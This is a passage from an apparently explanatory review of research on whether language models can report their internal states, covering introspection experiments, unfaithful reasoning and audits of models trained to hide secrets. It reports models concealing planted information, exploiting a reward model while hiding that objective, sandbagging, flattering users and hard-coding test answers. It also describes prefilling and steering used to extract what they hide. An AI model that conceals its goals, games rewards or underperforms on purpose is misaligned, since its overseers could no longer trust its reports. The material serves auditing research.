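The strongest ablation reduced accuracy on a separate set of two-step questions almost to zero but left most next-word predictions in ordinary text unchanged.

Many of the tasks in the second row require long answers, in which small errors could build up from token to token. This can't be the whole explanation, because trivia answers also got worse even though they are short, and mathematics held up better when the model wrote out many steps. The researchers think the written steps replace content the model would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. If so, an overseer who reads the steps may see some of the same intermediate results that the lens detects.

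The trivia result complicates the division between automatic and deliberate processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. That fits the exam questions, where the prompt includes the right answer, but not the trivia questions, where the model has to produce it. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar split when models recognised correct answers that they would rarely write.

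### The comparison with human report

The title of the Anthropic paper refers to global workspace theory, which holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious and that people become aware of information when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised systems can read. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) compares the J-space with what is known about human report. The commentators differ on the separate question of whether any of this bears on experience.

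People also act on information they can't report accurately. Dehaene and Naccache point out that some visual illusions change what people say they see without necessarily changing how they move. People are fairly good at describing slow, step-by-step thinking, but they often make up explanations for the rest of their thinking. Dehaene and Naccache suspect that language models are similar, and cite an earlier finding that a model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them.

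Capacity is harder to compare. Most estimates put human working memory at three or four items, far below 25 directions. Dehaene and Naccache think 25 is an overcount, because several directions can describe one object or scene, and they think the lower counts from the word lists are more accurate.

In people, a stimulus near the threshold of awareness tends to enter the workspace fully or not at all. After the first draft of the Anthropic paper, the researchers tested for a similar effect by blending the embeddings of two country names and inserting the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was close to one country or the other, and the switch was sharper in the J-space than outside it. This effect starts at the same depth where the lens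 begins to give readable lists. It also appears in measurements that don't use the lens, so the boundary is probably not just an artefact of the lens.

Another test that Dehaene and colleagues suggested gave a less clear result. The model read a sentence that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either that country or one the sentence was not about. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier of the middle layers left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told to avoid it. The later layers must therefore have been able to recover the country from something other than that direction. Removing the direction from the later layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks.

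### Why a tenth of the variance is not a tenth of the knowledge

The variance figure doesn't support the conclusion that a model can report less than a tenth of what it knows, partly because variance measures size.

Both parts of an activation may hold the same information. In the Spanish experiment, the model still had information that led it to continue in Spanish after the researchers changed the J-space label at the question. Normally the model could report that information, because the label held it too. Nobody has measured how much of the other 93% of a concept vector repeats what the J-space part holds and how much is detail the model can't put into words.

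The figure also describes only one layer at one position. As the bank's model reads a 2,000-token contract, it can bring many more than 25 directions into the J-space in turn, and a later question can use them because attention gives the model access to earlier positions. Information outside the J-space can also enter it on request, as the line length did. Most of what a model knows, such as the capital of France, is stored in its weights and isn't in any activation until a prompt calls it up.

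Counting features gives a somewhat different share. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features. After setting aside the features that merely produce the next token, they found that at most about 15% of the rest aligned with the J-space. Many of the features outside it did routine jobs, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation. An overseer loses little if a model can't report those. Missing a sign of forgery would matter more, and we can't tell from either percentage whether such a sign would be inside the J-space.

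### Concepts without a token of their own

The J-space also captures only part of what the model can report, because the lens has one direction per token. The model can say "photosynthesis", but its tokeniser splits the word, so the lens shows only "phot". Similarly, "blackmail" appears as "black". A sum of these directions also doesn't show how the concepts are related.

The researchers built a second lens for longer words. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that the word would naturally complete. They then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages and adjusted the result to pick out what was specific to the word. On two-step questions, this "template lens" worked about equally well however many tokens the unstated concept had, while the J-lens got much worse as the number rose. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for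 Beethoven changed the stated nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the first tokens of the two names did not. Some of what the basic method assigns to the remainder is therefore reportable.

Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer. It also covers only words listed in advance. Another version, trained on Haiku 4.5 to propose short phrases, explained an average of 31% of the activations' variance. This figure can't be compared with the 10% because the researchers first rescaled the activations to even out their directions, but it suggests that a richer vocabulary captures more of the activations.

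The lens's results also depend on the language of the tokens. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote another of the commentaries. He and two junior researchers applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of poetry without context, the lens listed phrases meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence". When they steered against the directions for these phrases, the model was less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda calls the results preliminary, but suspects that English-language models have similar representations that don't correspond to any single token.

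Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, suggest that the J-space may approximate a true workspace whose units would be concepts rather than tokens. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" have separate J-lens directions but might be one concept in the true workspace, while "sheepdog" might be a concept with no J-lens direction. They accept that some of the model's representations are more accessible than others. They are less sure that the accessible ones form a single system, since many separate mechanisms could each make some representations easy to report.

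### Replication on another model

Nanda's team also repeated several of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over only 25 passages. The individual results were mixed, but Nanda considers the core claims replicated and is convinced that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory that the lens can partly read.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Exchanging the item the model reports | Weak effect in the expected direction |
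| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Division of layers into bands | Similar, but less clean |
| Intermediate words in another language | Replicated |
| Two-step questions | Exchanging the answer always worked better than exchanging the unstated step |
| Planned rhymes and mental arithmetic | Not replicated |

Nanda suggests that Qwen is the weaker model, that his team may have made mistakes, and that the team's two-step questions were too easy. If a model represents France and Paris in nearly the same way, swapping one will also change the other, so the test can't show whether the swap affected the intermediate step or the answer. The weak effect on verbal report matters most here because the Anthropic work started from verbal report. Nanda's list of experiments does not include the one that splits a concept vector into a J-space part and a remainder, with its clamping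 control.

He expects the lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others, and would use it more to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour than to confirm them. He is also cautious about experiments that remove directions and then let the model write freely, such as the one in which the Anthropic researchers removed the directions for words connected with being tested. Removing a word's direction may mainly stop the model from writing that word, which then affects everything it writes afterwards. This doubt applies less to the experiment that split concept vectors, because the researchers looked only at the next word.

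## Whether reports about internal states come from those states

Suppose the bank's model calls the contract a forgery and adds that it noticed the conflicting dates while writing its summary. The investigator can check the first claim against the notary's records. The second claim is about the model's own earlier activations, and a model that had noticed nothing could still write it, because models learn from text by people, who often say such things when they find a mistake.

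### When a self-report is introspective

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's report about its internal state as introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer fails this condition if it is only repeating what it learned in training. The state must also influence the report through the activations rather than through text the model has already written, which anyone can read. Finally, the model must in some sense register the state before describing it. If someone strengthens the "love" direction and the model writes "I am thinking about love", it may only have begun a stock phrase and then filled in the most likely word, which would not meet this condition. Lindsey has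 only indirect evidence on this last condition.

Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, count a process as introspection only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could do with the same amount of computation or less. They test this with the sampling temperature, which divides every logit before the softmax. If the logit for YES is 2 higher than the logit for NO, YES is 55 times as likely as NO at a temperature of 0.5 but only 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 2, so high temperatures produce odder text. A model can sometimes name its own temperature after writing a sentence, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes tests in which a different model, given the same prompt and sentence, did just as well. This makes sense because the temperature is applied after the last layer and can affect the model's activations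 only through the words the model has already chosen.

Models can also report truthfully on themselves by drawing on general knowledge about language models. In quick experiments on recent Claude and OpenAI models, *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) found that models could name their family but not their version, unless a system prompt told them. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own capabilities. When Variengien let models search the web and test themselves, most of the changes in their answers came from working out when their training data ended and assuming they were a model released after that date, which an outsider could also have done.

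### Planting a state and asking about it

Nobody knows in advance what a model's activations should lead it to report, so Lindsey added known content to them. Lindsey made concept vectors for 50 words, using the same method as for the soccer vector earlier, and added them one at a time to the activations at one layer while the model answered a different question. The prompt explained that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether the model detected one. A second model counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, said there was an injected thought, identified it correctly, and reported the detection before mentioning the concept. The last rule excludes replies in which the model starts writing about amphitheatres, for example, and then infers from its own text that something is wrong.

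Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength, with the injection about two-thirds of the way through its layers. It never claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one, so its false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. In most of the remaining injection trials, it missed the injection, sometimes even though the injection visibly affected its reply. With "ocean" injected, one reply read: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

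The false alarm rate can't show whether an injection makes the model say yes to everything, because it is measured on trials without an injection. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. In another version of the prompt, the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention the injected concept without claiming a detection. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

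Another experiment depended less on the model's willingness to talk about injected thoughts. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply as if the model had written it, then asked whether the word was intended. The model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey had also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the word, the model more often called it intended. The text was the same both times, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations. The investigator's question about the contract is similar, since it is also about what the model represented earlier.

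### A tendency to say yes

In smaller models, injection can produce an apparent detection by shifting answers to yes in general. The right comparison is between the change in the YES–NO margin m on two questions:

D = Δm("Do you detect an injected thought?") − Δm("Can humans breathe underwater?")

If an injection raises the margin from −4 to 1 on both questions, the model starts to claim detections, but D is zero. If the margin on the other question rises only to −3.5, D is 4.5, and the shift is mostly specific to the question about thoughts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) made this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B at eight layers and five strengths. In all 40 combinations, the general shift accounted for the whole increase. *Introspection or entropy?*, another critique of the open-weight results, used a similar test and concluded that current open models do not meet its criteria for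 introspection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) has stronger evidence for larger open models. The researchers injected 500 concepts into Gemma 3 27B. For pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, they injected the difference between the two vectors, then the same difference with its sign reversed. If detection came only from pushing the activations along one "yes" direction, the model could detect at most one of these two injections. It detected both in 23.3% of pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of concepts that it usually missed.

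They also traced part of the mechanism. Some features in later layers, which they call gates, promote the answer "no" by default. Various earlier features respond to an injection and suppress the gates, which allows the model to say yes. Naming the concept relies mostly on other, later parts of the model. Naming is less surprising than detection because a strong enough "bread" direction will make almost any model write "bread", so it matters that the two are separate.

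| Model | What counts as success | With an injection | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Detects and names the concept | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Detects something | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | Detects something | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B before post-training | Detects something | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |

The last row shows why a detection rate can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about equally often whether or not there was one. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B released a copy of the model after each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. False alarms remained after the model was trained to imitate good replies, and disappeared after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another.

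Removing the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests raised detection by 53 points and false alarms by about 7. The researchers suspect that training to refuse also teaches models to deny having thoughts. The result resembles the one in the logic task, where the threshold was misplaced and a model's margins were informative even though its answers were not.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) provides similar evidence. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters denied that a concept had been injected into its earlier context, but the logit lens showed signs of detection that weakened in the final layers. Asking the model directly would therefore have suggested that it detected nothing. Adding accurate information to the prompt about how models might introspect raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The same prompt made the model's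 answers more informative about which of nine concepts had been injected, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17.

### A null result in eight models

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models, with up to 15 billion parameters, while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the models whether their computation had changed. Each altered run had a matching sham run with the same question and no alteration.

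The answers distinguished the two with an AUC of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs. With so many pairs, Ferrara could rule out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points over guessing. But probes on the activations detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral-7B. Probes on later layers made no errors on the 48 test examples, so the information was still present almost to the point where the models wrote their answers.

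Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words. That fits the data, although the very precise estimate comes entirely from Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. The comparison of all eight models rests on 508 pairs, and two of the eight often failed to return a usable answer. Qwen also reported no change on almost every trial, which fixes its AUC at 0.5 regardless of its logits. Its stated confidence in those answers did vary, and was lower after a real alteration (AUC 0.647).

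The alterations also differed from Lindsey's because they corresponded to no particular concept, so there was nothing for the models to name. In Lindsey's experiments, even Opus 4.1 rarely detected random vectors (9 of 100 trials, at a much higher strength). Ferrara's result is good evidence that small models do not report arbitrary disturbances when asked, but it doesn't show whether a larger model could report a meaningful one.

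### Whether detecting a disturbance is introspection

Even a model that passes these tests might not be detecting a specific thought. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require that a test not be solvable from the input, and that success depend on a representation of the model's own states, beyond the representations it uses for the task. They re-examined experiments in which models detected tampering with their activations, and found that the models could not reliably distinguish this tampering from changes to the input text. The models may have noticed only that something was unusual, without knowing whether the change was in their activations or in the text.

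Singh and colleagues also examined an experiment in which models learned from examples in the prompt to predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input predicted the labels equally well, so predicting them did not require access to the activations.

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) examined how difficult the information is to find. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, added a strong vector to the activations of one of them, and asked the model which sentence had changed. The model had to choose one of the nine, so a tendency to say yes could not help it.

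| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, the activations already held nearly all the information a probe needed, but the model could report none of it. By the end of training, it could report most of it. The result depended heavily on the injection layer. Moving the injection from the first layer (layer 0) to layer 6 reduced the final model's accuracy to 37.7%, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

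The first row is more damaging to claims of introspection. An untrained network has learned nothing about itself, but a disturbance still leaves a trace that attention carries forward to later tokens. In another test on untrained networks, a probe could still identify the disturbed sentence with above-chance accuracy after 256 further tokens. A trained model that reports the location of the disturbance may be using this trace. That would satisfy the requirement that the state caused the report, but it would not show that the model could report, for example, why it approved a loan.

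### Why the strongest candidates remain untested

Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and reviewed a year of results. Shiller calls the evidence "fairly messy". Some models deny having mental states because of how they describe themselves, which can hide a real detection. Much of the apparent success also has explanations that do not involve introspection. Shiller thinks these factors generally undermine the case for introspection but do not settle the question.

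Defenders can reply that the best results come from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and outsiders cannot inject concepts into those models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* also acknowledges that the yes-bias it found in an 8-billion-parameter model may not arise in larger ones. Anthropic's later work on Sonnet 4.5 found that correct reports depended on the J-space part of the injected concept, which is hard to explain by a general tendency to say yes. Shiller accepts that the most plausible candidates are closed models, but argues that the burden of proof now falls on the companies. If ordinary explanations account for the same behaviour in open models, researchers with access to the closed ones need to show that those models are different.

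Lindsey's controls address the simplest version of the yes-bias objection for Opus 4.1, but not Singh and colleagues' point about unusual inputs, which no independent group can test on the model. Even on the most favourable reading, Opus 4.1 missed about 80% of the injections under the best conditions Lindsey found.

### Reports of knowing

Overseers more often need a model to report whether it knows something. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could supply English and Chinese words from their definitions. The researchers counted a word as failed if the model did not produce it in any of 21 attempts. When asked to name the belief that countries should conduct their foreign relations independently, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, although it picked the correct word, "unilateralism", from four options every time. When told that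 the word began with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts.

After the researchers rejected the model's answer, it replied that it did not know the word. A person in this position might say that the word was on the tip of their tongue. Across models, tip-of-the-tongue reports were about equally likely for words the model could recognise and words it couldn't (odds ratio 1.06, with a plausible range of 0.75 to 1.50), so they carried almost no information about which words it could recognise. How often a model made these reports depended mainly on its family. In a test of 14 models on English words, the number of reports ranged from 4 for Gemma 3 27B to 1,468 for Mistral 7B, although the number of words they failed to produce but could recognise differed only about fourfold.

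The researchers also compared several ways of predicting whether a model would fail to name a word.

| Signal | What it requires | Separates failures from successes |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | A question before the attempt | No better than chance |
| Probability of "Yes" | The same question, and access to logits | Better than chance |
| Probe | Activations before the attempt | Better than chance |
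| Probability that its own answer is true | An answer, and access to logits | Better than the probe |
| Entropy of the answers | Twenty sampled answers | Better than the probe |

The four computed signals had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.84. Comparing the first two rows is most instructive because both come from asking the model whether it could pick the word out of four options. The model's probability of saying yes contained information that was missing from its stated rating.

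The question asks about recognition, so a model that can recognise "unilateralism" but not produce it should give a high rating. This makes production a slightly unfair test of the stated rating. But among the failed words, the ratings also predicted recognition at close to chance, with an AUC of 0.48 to 0.56, even with a version of the question designed to spread the ratings out.

Entropy measures how widely the sampled answers vary. If a share p_i of them give answer i,

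H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

If ten of twenty answers are of one kind and five each are of two others, their entropy is 1.5 bits. If all twenty are identical, the entropy is zero, which makes it look as if the model has learned the word "isolationism". Entropy can reveal uncertainty, but it cannot detect an error that the model makes every time.

Training a model to state its confidence does not necessarily fix this. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering, whether they would get factual questions right. The models' confidence came to track their accuracy on questions like those in training, but on other subjects it tracked how consistently they would give the same answer, which is a fact about the models but not about whether they are right.

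Even the successful signals in Xia and colleagues' study are weak evidence of introspection. The other five models' average failure rate on a word predicted whether a model would fail on it better than any probe did. For Chinese words, a simple difficulty measure based on four features of each item also outperformed the probes. The probes may mostly have detected that a word was hard. That is enough for flagging doubtful answers, but it is not evidence that the model has private knowledge of its own memory.

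### Reports of causes

To explain how it reached an answer, a model must report how one internal state led to another, which is more than reporting what a state contains. In 2025, Lindsey and others at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the size of the sum, another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

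The explanation describes a correct way to add, but not the way the model added. It most likely comes from the many explanations of arithmetic in the training data. The model may also have had no more accurate explanation to report. Both paths contributed to the answer, but neither needed to produce a description of itself, and asking can only retrieve information that exists in some usable form. In Gekhman and colleagues' study of factual questions, by contrast, a probe found a correct answer that the model had failed to give.

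A model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer, as hint experiments show. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C only when the hint is present, the hint almost certainly made the difference, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025 with several kinds of hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

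These figures measure what the models mentioned without being asked. A model that left out the hint might have reported its influence if asked, so the figures don't show that it was unable to. Such a report would not have to come from introspection, because the hint is in the prompt and an outsider who read the prompt and the answer could guess what had happened. But the outsider would need to suspect the hint, which is less likely when the model's reasoning supports C without mentioning it. For the bank, the equivalent would be a model that approves a loan because the applicant is well known and then writes three paragraphs about income and collateral.

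Information can also go missing between the written reasoning and the final answer. Ferrara mentions work on DeepSeek R1 in which the reasoning contained politically sensitive material that the answer systematically left out. Someone who reads both can catch this kind of omission, but reading both would not have revealed how Haiku did its sum.

### Reports of behaviour

Models do better at describing how they tend to act. In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model on the same facts about the first. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which is the comparison with an outsider that Song and colleagues ask for. When the researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training, its predictions matched the new behaviour more closely than the old, even though the training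 did not include the new answers to those hypothetical questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless calls the overall evidence for such privileged access mixed. It contrasts this result with the finding, described earlier, that a model's judgments about grammar do not track its own probabilities any better than they track other models' probabilities.

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier option in economic decisions. The training examples never mentioned risk-taking as a trait, but the model then described itself as bold and willing to take risks. Models trained to write insecure code likewise reported that their code was less secure. These descriptions could not have come from general knowledge about GPT-4o, because the behaviours were new.

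The state that training created probably caused the reports, but not necessarily through self-examination. Training may have strengthened something like a "risk" direction that affects both choices and descriptions, and the model might then use bold language about many things. The result also doesn't extend to every trained behaviour. Agarwal's recipe model learned to avoid five ingredients but named almost none of them when asked which ingredients it would avoid that a traditional chef would use. The results may differ because riskiness is a broad trait that affects every choice in the training data, while a list of banned ingredients is specific and comes up only in some recipes. However, the models also differed greatly in size.

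Plunkett and colleagues (2025) tested more precise reports. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly generated weights, which amounts to picking the option with the higher score:

score = Σ_i w_i x_i

Each feature x_i of an option, such as how much light a flat gets, has a weight w_i, which is how much it counts. A model might learn a weight of 80 for light and −30 for distance from a park. It was trained only on the choices, but could afterwards report the weights with fair accuracy. It could not have guessed them from what people usually want in a flat, because they were random. Training the models to report some weights correctly then improved their reports about other decisions, including ones for which they had not been given artificial preferences.

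### Training models to explain themselves

That last result suggests that self-reports might improve partly with practice. Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how changes to their activations affect the output, and which parts of an input influence the answer. A model generally learned to explain its own computations better than a different model did, even when the other model was more capable. The model again had an advantage over an outsider, and here the researchers could check its explanations against measurements of its internals.

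MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* argues for this approach over training a separate model to interpret the first. Rewarding a model for behaviour that matches its short explanations could make it more predictable, and might let users change its behaviour by instruction. The author says the research is at an early stage and needs more validation.

Success after training doesn't show whether the model could make the report before. Ferrara fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 400 altered directions, after which it correctly classified all 100 trials with new directions and all 100 sham trials. Before training, the model had said "no change" almost every time. The fine-tuning adjusted weights throughout the network, so it may have created a new detector, as training a probe does. Rubin and colleagues also warn that a model can learn to report a signal accurately by relying on something correlated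 with it. Training on direct changes to the signal reduces this problem.

A smaller intervention gives clearer evidence that the model already had the ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that training a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the activations regardless of the input, raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms. Because the vector is the same whether or not someone has injected a concept, it carries no information about which case holds. The model must already have been computing most of the difference, and the vector made it more likely to report it.

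## What indirect questions, steering and fine-tuning bring out

Suppose a bank's model calls a forged contract genuine. It may have missed the forgery, or it may have detected it without reporting it. An investigator who tries a cleverer question can't tell whether the new answer is more accurate without already knowing the truth. Researchers avoid this problem by training a model to conceal a fact they chose, then scoring each method by how often it recovers that fact.

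### Three planted secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One, based on Gemma 2 9B, gives hints about a secret word such as "gold" but won't say it. It learned this from 300 conversations that hint at the word without containing it and 150 examples of refusing to reveal it. Another Gemma model treats every user as a woman (or, in a second version, as a man), for example when it recommends a daily intake of iron. It learned this from 500 exchanges, and it learned from further examples to reply that it can't tell the user's gender.

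The third model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary request and a second instruction in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. It learned from about 43,000 examples to follow the encoded instruction, for example by answering in the style of a telegram, and from 5,000 more never to reveal that instruction.

The researchers checked that the models had learned their secrets. For example, when asked to hint at any word it liked, the first model hinted at its secret word. They then had a smaller model, the auditor, guess the secret from the output of one method and one exchange in which the user directly demanded the secret from the secret-keeper. The auditor had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the encoded instruction. GPT-4 rated how close the best of the five came, so the last column below shows similarity scores, not accuracies.

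| What the auditor received | Secret word | User's gender | Encoded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 1.1% | 50.5% | 13.4 |
| Answer, and tokens from the logit lens | 4.1% | 66.2% | 21.4 |
| Answer, and tokens closest to the activations | 2.8% | 57.9% | 52.2 |
| Answer, and descriptions of active features | 1.4% | 87.0% | 26.3 |
| Answer, and a reply whose opening the auditor supplied | 4.3% | 95.5% | 95.9 |
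| Answer, and a user's message written by the model | 7.2% | 97.7% | 96.8 |

Direct questions failed almost completely, since guessing alone gets the gender right half the time. The last two methods use only text. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply, as if it had already agreed to answer, and the model continues. In the other, the investigator has the model write the user's side of the conversation, hoping that training taught it to keep the secret only on the assistant's side. This method scored highest for all three secrets, with prefilling close behind on two of them. Both require control over the raw text that the model continues, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give.

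The activations did worse partly because of the questions. When a model refuses to reveal its secret, its activations may not represent the secret at all. They were much more useful when the model was answering ordinary requests, such as for a hint. The auditor guessed the word from the hints alone 42.1% of the time, and 85.1% when it also saw the tokens closest to the activations. Descriptions of active features raised its accuracy on gender from 51.8% to 85.4%, and the best readings raised the score for the instruction from 23.7 to 48.8. The same readings from the original, untrained models did not help with the word or the gender. An investigator who can read activations should therefore read them while the model is using the information, not only while questioning it.

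The 7.2% for the secret word understates what that model could report. When the researchers supplied the opening of its reply, it rarely refused but often named a wrong word. When they also asked for the word in another language, it gave the right one far more often. They think training had suppressed the English token "gold" but not the concept. The high scores for the encoded instruction may reflect the trained model decoding it afresh when made to reveal it, since the original Llama could already decode some Base64.

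### Audits without a known question

Unlike real auditors, those auditors knew what kind of secret to look for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores replies during training, and to hide that objective. Teams of people then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

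An exercise like this can't be repeated once people know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it and others from documents that described it. All had further training not to confess. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses matched the behaviour.

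With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs, usually by noticing behaviours such as flattery in the model's ordinary replies. Few successes came from a model confessing, so the figure reflects what models did more than what they reported about themselves.

Prefilling, having the model write the user's side, and having it continue plain text with no chat format did not help when the agent wrote the inputs itself (success rates of 34.5–35.0%). When a second model generated many varied inputs, the rates rose to 51.6%, 53.2% and 58.0% respectively. The gains came mostly from models trained on documents. For models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, no tool raised the success rate more than 2.1 points above chat alone.

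Tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training. In one case, feature descriptions raised the number of runs that detected a bias against AI regulation from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, although two of the text-only tools reached 15 in 16.

Despite these results, the activations may still have contained the information. One model wrote fixed answers to programming tests instead of solving the problems. Its features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Agents also underused text-only tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it. The benchmark therefore measures how useful a tool is together with how well the agent uses it.

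A model can also learn to describe its own hidden behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of one model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. They then attached the adapter to models that had not been used to train it. In their comparison on AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that used activations.

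They also tried the adapter on an open copy of the model with the hidden objective. Over 100 general questions, that model reported 2 of its 52 behaviours without the adapter and 16 with it. It had been trained directly on 15 of those 16 and had generalised to the other. It never reported that it was optimising for the reward model's score, the objective behind all 52.

Some of the adapter's reports are false. Two models from another study had learned to underperform deliberately on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. With the adapter, they described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of replies, but similar models that did not sandbag also described it in 15.8% of replies.

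A newer training method has improved such reports only modestly. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, averaged the weights of pairs of trained copies and had the adapter describe both behaviours at once, so that it could not just memorise the copies. On Qwen versions of the AuditBench models, the share of replies that identified the hidden behaviour rose by 4.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 31%, which implies an increase from about 15% to 20%. For models trained on documents and then given the stronger training against confession, the gain was 0.36 percentage points.

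### Steering towards the truth

Steering a model towards honesty requires a direction in its activations that is associated with honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) derives one from 306 pairs of exchanges. Both replies in a pair make the same statement, such as that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal, but one follows an instruction to be accurate and the other an instruction to give false information. As with the "forged" direction for contracts, the researchers took the difference between the two average activations. They added a multiple of it halfway or three-quarters of the way through the model, choosing the layer and strength on ten practice questions. The wording of the replies can't account for the difference because it is identical within each pair, but the instructions differ, so the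 direction may represent "I was told to be accurate" as much as "this is true".

They tested it on two Qwen3 models whose developers had trained them to censor political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Some other methods produced true answers more reliably than steering did. A second direction, taken from a single pair of replies, one in which the model admitted an intention to deceive and one in which it denied it, worked about as well as the first.

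In AuditBench, steering towards honesty lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they didn't have, and the agent followed the false leads. This may be due to the examples used to derive the steering direction. If the honest reply in a pair is a confession, the direction will push a model towards confessing even when it has nothing to confess. Experiments with injected thoughts have a similar problem, because a general push towards YES can look like detection. Another direction, derived from the difference between an ordinary opening and one that tends to draw out confessions, did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

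An admission under steering is therefore weak evidence until the investigator has applied the same steering to a model with nothing to hide.

### What a few examples can release

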